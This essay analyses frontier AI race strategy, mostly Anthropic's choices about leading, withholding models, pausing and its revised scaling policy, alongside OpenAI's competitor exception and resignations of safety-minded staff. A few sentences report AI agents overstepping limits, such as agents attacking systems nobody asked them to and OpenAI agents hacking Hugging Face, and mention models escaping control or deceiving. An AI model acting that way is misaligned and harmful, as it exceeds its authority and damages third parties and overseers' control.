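Safety researchers need models close to the frontier, but those models don't have to be the best. A company that stays a few months behind gives the leader less reason to hurry, and it can learn from the leader's accidents. But it loses the customers who want the strongest model.

Anthropic at first leaned toward holding back. It kept most of its capability research private because, as it explained in its 2023 essay on its core views, it didn't want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

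People close to Anthropic disagree about whether it ever promised not to advance the frontier. By one secondhand account, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz sincerely believed that the company had an explicit policy against doing so. Some employees replied that this was never a commitment, though it may have been the company's strategy for a while. The 2023 essay supports the employees, because in it Anthropic described an aim and didn't rule out releasing the best model. But investors and recruits may have relied on what they thought they heard, and they can't hold Anthropic to a strategy it never wrote down.

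The strategy didn't last. A month after the essay appeared, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to stay behind for long. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the standard tests the company reported.

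*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Amodei was arguing that the race to the top works only for a company at the frontier. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Calvin's complaints, including one about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

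Even a company that wants to follow its rivals may find it hard to time its launches, because it can't see their unreleased models and its own take months to build. If it plans to launch three months after a rival and the rival's launch is delayed by four months, it will unintentionally launch first.

### Holding back a finished model

Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals and gives rivals nothing to copy or beat. The developer can still study the model, but it loses sales. Anthropic's strongest models have been off the market four times, and the company didn't always make the choice:

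| When | What customers couldn't use | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 to March 2023** | The first Claude | Anthropic | Safety research came first |
| **February to June 2026** | Mythos-class models, except for a few partners in cyber defence | Anthropic | Safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready |
| **Summer 2026, for nearly three weeks** | Fable and Mythos models | The US government, through export controls | A security vulnerability |
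| **From November 2026** | New frontier models | Anthropic | Safety and security measures had to catch up |

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research without releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when its lead over public models had shrunk. At best, Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by about eight months. It may have achieved less than that, because rivals also react to models they think a company is holding back, and OpenAI may have rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch.

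The 2026 hold was more clearly about misuse. Anthropic had determined that Mythos posed unique cybersecurity threats, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei estimates that by waiting until June, the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's researchers normally use unreleased models to build the next ones, so the company probably lost more of its lead with customers than in research. For the same reason, the hold did little to slow the race in capabilities.

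In early October, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Defenders therefore had about eight months between the first Mythos-class model and a comparable Chinese one, and for four of those months the public had no access to either. This delay was useful because defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it, but it could only be temporary because Anthropic controlled only its own model.

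Amodei included the Mythos delay in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. An outsider can't tell how much of a delay a company chose for safety and how much it would have needed anyway, for example because it had too few chips to run the model for customers.

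The summer interruption shouldn't count as restraint by Anthropic, because the government imposed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the White House pointed out a vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the dispute led to the export controls that took the models offline. The commercial effects still resembled those of unilateral restraint, since Anthropic bore the cost while its competitors kept selling.

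On November 30, Anthropic announced the latest pause in releases, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier and kept selling them. A developer loses much less by pausing new releases when the products it already sells are among the best available.

### Selling nothing

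Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The founders announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Chatbots and other ordinary products need engineers, sales staff and a lot of computing power, and their launch dates tempt managers to cut tests short. The founders hoped that selling nothing would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

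The company depends on investors' patience instead. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, about as much as Anthropic's revenue for a little over two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever has argued that the comparison with larger rivals is misleading because they spend so much on running and selling products. But rivals can also use their revenue to train larger models and try to hire a small company's staff. After Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, the smaller company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta and Sutskever replaced him.

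In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He said people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it, since they find it hard to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet. The company had released no product at that point.

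His second reason is a serious objection to the original plan. Engineers have made aircraft safer partly by learning from accidents, and a developer that releases nothing before superintelligence has no smaller accidents to learn from. It also has no customers to give it influence over the market. It is still part of the race, because rivals who believe that a secretive laboratory might suddenly succeed have a reason to hurry, and they can't examine its products to find out whether they are wrong.

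### Spending a lead

A developer could instead race until it reaches a critical stage, such as AI that can do most AI research, and then stop. It would use the months of its lead for safety work, with help from the new AI. In formal models of races, a longer lead lets a developer be more careful, which supports part of this plan.

How long can it stop for? A six-month lead allows a six-month pause if rivals keep their old pace, because they need six months to cover the distance. If copying lets them move one and a half times as fast, they cover it in 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 months. A leader that wants to restart while it is still two months ahead has even less time:

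| Rivals' speed, compared with before | Pause until rivals draw level | Pause until the lead is two months |
|---|---|---|
| **Half as fast** | 12 months | 8 months |
| **The same** | 6 months | 4 months |
| **One and a half times as fast** | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| **Twice as fast** | 3 months | 2 months |

Rivals could speed up because a leader shows them what works. They can train on the answers of its models, a practice called distillation, and adopt its proven efficiency improvements. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

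The effect of a pause therefore depends on what the leader pauses. If it stops training after releasing its best model, followers can keep learning from that model until they catch up. If it also withholds new models from the public, followers have less to learn from. ChinaTalk gives the example of American developers delaying every release by an extra six months. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months, they lose six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap may hardly change. A leader that plans to stop could probably extend its lead by releasing less beforehand, but it would also earn less.

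This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want forecasters to estimate what the gap would be after a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. Only the second part should shrink when American developers release less or guard their work better.

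An advantage in computing power may also matter more than a lead of a few months. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could regain lost ground after a pause. A single company can rely on this much less, because its main American rivals also have enormous supplies of chips.

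A leader may never feel far enough ahead to stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a larger lead was always better. A company could reason the same way. If it stops while its lead is short, it risks being overtaken, and even if the lead grows, it can find reasons to save it for a more dangerous stage.

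In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began using a small part of its lead to reduce risk. It delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, exempts safety, alignment and security research.

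*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because it had told investors in October of a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

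Its shares nevertheless rose about 7% on the day of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Six weeks is also short compared with the four months Anthropic held back Mythos. But delaying training slows the next generation of models, whereas holding back Mythos delayed only its sale.

### How long are the leads?

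Nobody has published a reliable measurement of the gaps between the leading American developers. The available estimates compare different things:

| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's lead, early 2026** | Several months | Amodei's recollection in October |
| **American and Chinese developers** | 6–7 months | ChinaTalk's estimate |
| **The same, if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely** | 13–14 months | ChinaTalk's estimate |
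| **The frontier and openly downloadable models** | 3–6 months | A September 2026 estimate |
| **Mythos and GLM-5.3 at cyberattacks** | About 8 months | Time from the first Mythos-class model to Anthropic's comparison |

Amodei was defending his company's record when he gave this figure, and he had reason to stress how much the company gave up. The figure also describes one unusual moment. By the autumn, Google had overtaken Anthropic on a public index and Anthropic had overtaken Google again, so the lead in released models was probably a matter of weeks.

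The gap that matters for safety is between companies' unreleased models, and each company knows only its own position. Suppose a developer believes it is four months ahead, but its lead could be anywhere from one month to seven. If it pauses for four months, there is about an even chance that a rival passes it before the pause ends. To be sure of staying ahead, it can pause for only one month. Uncertainty can therefore keep a developer from using most of its lead, even if the lead turns out to have been long.

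### Anthropic's promise to pause

A written promise to wait could help a company resist the temptation to keep going. METR, which first proposed the companies' safety frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), expected such policies to reduce the risk considerably, but not to be sufficient while they were voluntary. It also suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if its rivals rushed ahead, provided it had tried everything else and openly told its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

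According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy, adopted that September, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a catastrophe, but ordinary commercial competition didn't qualify.

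The main test of the promise came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its protections against biological and chemical weapons and released its newest model. Anthropic later concluded that it had managed this alone and at a reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to at higher levels. It considered defining the higher standards in a way that was easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

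Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a dangerous model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good.

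So Anthropic has made no commitment to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut safety work is strongest. It now promises to wait only while it has a "significant" lead. If the lead is six months and "significant" means more than two, it would wait four months at most, and less if rivals speed up.

Both commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has found the term difficult to define. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In July Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't count if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering either commitment.

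Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued in the policy that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited a political climate that had turned against regulation and its difficulty in proving how dangerous its models were.

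Defenders of the revision make another argument, which I find stronger. If declaring a model dangerous would stop the whole company, its staff are under great pressure to find that the model isn't dangerous. A promise with less drastic consequences makes it easier for them to be honest about the risk. That honesty matters more than before because the new policy requires regular reports on overall risk, and outside review of some of them.

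Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a commitment "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous" among those the company abandoned. Other critics recall employees assuring them that the policy was binding, and say that people chose careers on that basis. The company's defenders answer, correctly, that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause is supposed to hold when pausing becomes hard, and a company that can rewrite the promise at that point hasn't given up much freedom. Max Tegmark told Axios that Anthropic was the most striking case of a lab giving in to incentives, because it had always talked "such a big game about safety".

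In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops lowers the total risk even when its rivals continue, so the argument that pausing alone is useless also goes too far. Anthropic can reply that the labs in the model are all equally careful, and that the world loses more when the most careful one drops out. That reply depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals, and on whether it would stay that way under pressure.

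Anthropic continued to wait at times after dropping the promise. The Mythos hold began in the same month as the revision. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover, and in the autumn it delayed its next training run. It has visibly waited more since giving up the strict promise than it did while the promise was in force, although its models have also become more dangerous. But its restraint is now less predictable, because a rival or government planning around it would have to trust management's judgement each time.

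### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its rules ten months before Anthropic's revision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But it also said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

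If OpenAI makes an adjustment, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would know when competition had lowered OpenAI's standards. However, OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision.

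Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this exception. OpenAI can defend it on grounds of marginal risk. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second model with similar abilities adds less danger than the first did. By withholding the second model, OpenAI would lose customers and protect few people.

But every developer can reason in the same way. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each further model with loosened safeguards adds one percentage point. Each of four other companies could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 14%. Extra models also give attackers more chances to find one whose safeguards fail. The argument that one more model adds little risk is even weaker for loss of control, since each company's model could escape separately.

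OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than a careless rival keeps its safeguards from falling to the rival's level, but they can still fall to just above it. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and Europe, and still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Those laws may limit how far it can adjust its safeguards in practice. Where they don't, the least careful company able to build a dangerous model strongly influences how careful OpenAI has to be.

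## Does one more careful developer lower the total risk?

A company that joins the race adds a strong competitor, whether it hopes to win or to shape the market. Judging either strategy means comparing the world with the company to the world as it would have been without it. Nobody can observe the second world, but a simple calculation shows what we would need to know about it.

Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The risk is 20% if a careless developer wins and 10% if a careful one does. Without the careful company, a careless one is certain to win. If the careful company enters, three things change:

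1. It wins with probability 0.3, and the risk is then 10 points lower. On average this is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.
2. Its example lowers its rivals' risk by *m* points. This counts only when a rival wins, so it is worth 0.7 × *m*.
3. Its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* points whoever wins.

Entry therefore lowers the total risk only if

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × *m* > *d*.

If rivals learn nothing from the newcomer, *m* is 0, and entry helps as long as the extra haste adds less than 3 points of risk. If *m* is 2, the limit rises to 4.4. Even a company with no chance of winning could justify adding up to 2 points of risk through haste if it cut its rivals' risk by more than that.

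These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how careful the newcomer is. If its own risk is 18% instead of 10%, its chance of winning lowers the total risk by only 0.6 points. With *m* at 2, the limit on *d* then drops from 4.4 to 2.

### If every developer's system is dangerous

Adding a more careful developer can raise the total risk if any developer could cause the disaster, including one that comes third. If three careless developers each have an independent 20% risk of causing it, the chance that all three avoid it is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the total risk is 48.8%. Adding a fourth developer with an independent 10% risk raises the total to 53.9%, even though its risk is half that of each of the others and it doesn't make them rush.

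If every developer's risk counts, the newcomer has to cut each rival's risk by about 2.9 percentage points to keep the total from rising. If its entry also makes everyone hastier, adding a point to each developer's risk, including its own, it has to cut each rival's by about 4.2 points. If it cuts each rival's risk by 2 points (*m* = 2) and causes no extra haste, its entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 15.6% when only the winner's risk counts, but raises it from 48.8% to 50.4% when every developer's does.

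In this second version, winning the race lowers the total risk only if the winner can then stop the others. Otherwise, a careful developer can lower the risk only by influencing its rivals. This favours the market-shaping strategy, but only if the influence is strong.

A careful newcomer might also replace a careless company instead of adding to the number of developers. If the market has room for only three developers and the careful company pushes one of the others out, the risk falls to 42.4%. Training is so expensive that newcomers probably do displace other companies to some extent. But Anthropic's arrival in 2021 didn't stop Elon Musk from founding xAI two years later, so the market still had room for another developer.

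### How much did they speed up the race?

In 2025 a critic from the AI safety community called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" in an online essay. The critic described the essay as a one-sided case, written to answer the many defences Anthropic's staff had already published.

Much of the evidence predates Anthropic. At OpenAI, Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He wanted a language model good enough for people to give it feedback on human values, so the work was partly safety research. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won over Bill Gates, the last important doubter at Microsoft, which then invested $1 billion.

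Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. He wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead and argued against releasing the model immediately. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020. This was an early attempt to get ahead and then be careful, but the people who got the company ahead didn't control what it did next.

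DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but most of the money arrived after ChatGPT. Google merged its AI teams, Meta joined in on a huge scale, and Chinese investors began funding giant models. Hao concludes that no other company in Silicon Valley or China would have bet so much on larger models at that time. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

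Suppose each month of lost preparation adds half a point of risk. The 4.4-point limit then corresponds to about nine months, and a two-year acceleration would add 12 points. If the critic's guess is even roughly right, founding OpenAI probably did more harm than its example and its chance of winning could offset. But it is only a guess, and a month lost in 2020 may have mattered less than a month lost now, because few people worked on safety then and the models were too weak to study.

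This is weaker evidence against founding Anthropic, because its founders had already built GPT-3 and might otherwise have continued that work at OpenAI. Anthropic's contribution to *d* starts in 2021. In May 2023 it was the first to offer a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, and in October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that operated a web browser. The critic concedes that neither was a major advance. Anthropic's existence may have hurried its rivals more than its inventions did. If OpenAI did rush out ChatGPT because of the false rumour about a similar Anthropic product, Anthropic helped start the boom even though it was keeping its own chatbot off the market.

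By 2026 the company was no longer a follower. Nathan Calvin's complaints about it, which Mowshowitz reproduces, include deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on speeding up its own AI research. Any frontier company might do the same, but that doesn't settle whether the world needed another one.

In one of several replies to the essay, an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 said that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao wasn't a reliable source on the company. The employee didn't have time for a detailed rebuttal and was relying partly on information that isn't public, so outsiders can't give this reply much weight.

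Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has questioned whether the extra speed did harm. If developers had spent years training only small models, chips would have kept improving, and the first company to use them at full scale could have made a sudden and disruptive jump. Training larger models early gradually uses up this spare computing power, known as a "hardware overhang". In hindsight, Christiano thinks this benefit outweighed all the extra work safety researchers could have done in a slower field. The critic answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more. The enormous growth of chip production since ChatGPT favours the critic on this point, because developers have enlarged the supply they were supposed to be using up.

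Another defender argued that people worried about AI exaggerate the value of delay, because if they all refused to work on it, progress would slow only a little and the field would be left to people who care less about the danger. This seems right for most engineers, whom a company can replace within weeks. It is less convincing for founders, who raise billions of dollars, choose the direction of research and can start a race that others have to join.

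Founding one AI company also leads people to found others. Alberto Romero's *The Singularity Paradox* describes a chain of companies, each founded to keep an earlier one from winning. OpenAI's *d* should therefore include some of the haste that Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence caused, and its *m* should include any good they did.

### Where would the people and the money have gone?

Without Anthropic, many of its staff would probably have worked for OpenAI or Google. They would have made those companies more capable, and perhaps more careful. A company that attracts careful people shows its rivals better practices, but it also takes away the employees most likely to argue for them. If the example adds 2 points to *m* and the loss of those employees subtracts 3, *m* is −1, and the limit on *d* is 2.3 points instead of 4.4.

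Some careful people have moved between companies. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after his safety team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power. But people like him had been losing their arguments at OpenAI, so staying might have achieved little. Hao reports that the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic thought Altman had let dissenters believe they had a say until it was too late to change anything. People also move the other way. Romero mentions Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks and left Anthropic for OpenAI.

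The argument for investing in a careful company is different because the company might have found the money elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety work, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, he replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the company. Its founders had preferred investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy.

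Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. He expects his donations to be most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI companies would do well and he would have more to give. He admits the policy could be improved.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic and gave two reasons that don't depend on how much money the company would have raised. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he didn't want a financial stake to bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn acknowledged that the first reason had made him hesitate too. He also accepted part of a broader criticism, which is that other investors who worry about AI reason much as he does, so he could regard himself as choosing a policy for all of them. One refusal would have changed little, but if all of them had refused, Anthropic would have lost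 an endorsement that may have helped it recruit. Dai doubts that people's decisions are similar enough for this reasoning to work.

Tallinn is probably right that his money didn't speed Anthropic up much. That defence is weaker for founders and early employees, who were harder to replace than money.

### What the careful companies contributed

Both companies have produced a lot of safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, published the technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chris Olah's work on what happens inside models began to attract many young researchers while he was at OpenAI, and he continued it as a founder of Anthropic. The 2025 critic thinks this progress is too slow to make up for the acceleration, and notes that RLHF also made language models commercially useful. The critic and the Anthropic employee disagreed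 even about whether the company had published any important safety research.

Only the research that nobody would otherwise have done should count in a company's favour. Its scientists would have done some of its research at universities or other companies, though not the parts that need a frontier model. Research that stays inside a company also helps less. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that an employee who makes an important discovery about alignment may be under a strict agreement not to take it elsewhere. He adds that an aligned superintelligence takes far more resources to build than one that merely works, and that the leading companies spend most of their resources on building one that works.

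The assumed 10-point difference in care is also doubtful. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff have a much greater sense of responsibility than those at other companies. But he also meets people there who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their competitors. He thinks OpenAI's problems go deeper. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026, and the company dismissed three safety researchers around the same time.

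In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team the next month to join METR, thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident that severe partly through luck (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). He has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic or OpenAI, so his view is good evidence that the difference between them is real but smaller than their reputations suggest.

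The difference may also shrink because of the race. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) explains how this could happen to sincere people. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team. He believes the company selects for altruism. But employees who think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind. He left because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

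A company's belief that it is careful can raise both *d* and the company's own level of risk. Zarkesh's explanation fits Anthropic's shift from avoiding acceleration to arguing that it must be at the frontier, but that shift also has innocent explanations, such as the need for money to study larger models.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

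Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces Coxon's argument against the idea that one more careful developer helps. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks to civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood them well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company. He thought that anyone who takes it should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He believed one did, because recent accidents had made an agreement between American companies more feasible.

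He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he told The Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere. He therefore accepted that the company was careful but still rejected its strategy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. It also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

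Two months later Coxon was less certain. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he told an audience at Stanford he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI, which he agreed were "blood money". His shares don't weaken his argument, since if anything he stood to profit from the race he was warning against, but they do make him easy to criticize.

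### Should careful people leave?

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave too. Bengio is one of the scientists who developed deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that he had long avoided thinking about the dangers because he loved the work, and he asked researchers whether they were doing the same. He conceded that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety teams don't slow the race enough, since the companies mainly want the next model to be easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it alone would use advanced AI morally.

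Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, roughly what Anthropic took in every day in the third quarter of 2026. With that budget, LawZero can't yet employ many of the people Bengio wants to leave, or give them frontier models to study.

A mass departure also wouldn't simply undo the effects of founding a careful company. If Anthropic's most careful staff left and the company carried on, the world would lose the 3 points from its chance of winning and any benefit from its example, but most of the extra haste would remain. Leaving helps if it slows the company down, strengthens work elsewhere, or persuades the public and governments to act. As Benton describes it, his former colleagues think that less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but that they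 may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He hopes to escape this dilemma by assessing the companies from outside.

The effect of working at a frontier AI company depends heavily on the job. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that some safety, security and governance roles may be among the best ways to reduce the risk, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. A pretraining researcher like Coxon mainly adds capability, so his departure removes little safety work. An alignment researcher's departure would remove more. Rogero is more pessimistic about both kinds of researcher. He doesn't expect one more to improve the odds much, however well that person resists the company's incentives.

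Money is one of those incentives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's models. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, but recognised that owning shares could still distort his judgement. One reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might show that further training was unsafe.

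The employee who had defended Anthropic against the 2025 essay uses a different safeguard, a private list of events that would be grounds for quitting. One is a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy. Another participant asked whether the policy's 2026 revision counted. Such a list protects against gradual compromise only if it defines these events by what the company does, regardless of what its rules allow at the time.

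Employees can also push for change from inside. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to objections because they fear losing talent, and he urges staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. Coxon similarly said at Stanford that the companies talk about slowing down partly to prevent a mass exodus. Staff therefore have some power as long as they might leave, but they lose it once they have gone. The pace of work can also make that power hard to use. Robinson thought he should have stayed to change OpenAI's thinking, but found this next to impossible because everything was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

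The writer Scott Alexander has made the most systematic case against telling every careful person to quit the AI companies. Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before attacking it. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival depends on having people who understand alignment inside the companies, and mass resignations would remove them. He is weighing the possibility that resignations might make a pause more likely against the lower odds of survival if they don't.

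The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk is 5% with a pause and 40% without one, for an average of 33%. If mass resignations would raise the risk without a pause to 44%, they would also have to raise the chance of a pause to about 28% to keep the average at 33%. If the companies' safety teams make little difference, so that the risk without a pause rises only to 41%, a chance of about 22% is enough.

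Mowshowitz thinks public resignations obviously work, and the response to Coxon supports him, though the fiftieth resignation will attract less attention than the first. He also objects to treating the matter purely as a calculation. He thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself and requires an exceptionally good reason. Someone who accepts this can't justify creating a 10% risk just because a competitor would create a 20% one. Alexander's side can answer that people outside the companies would still face the 20% risk.

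## Can competing developers and countries slow down together?

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a careful employee who resigns may only make room for a less careful one. Both problems would be smaller if all the developers slowed down at once. In 2026, many of the people leading AI development asked for such a joint slowdown.

### The call for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It also says that every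 company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

They wanted the option to slow down later and weren't yet asking anyone to do so, which made the statement easier to sign for people who disagreed about how near the danger was. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

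Amodei went further in an essay on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was a serious incident in which autonomous agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

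Amodei still thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good way to use the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

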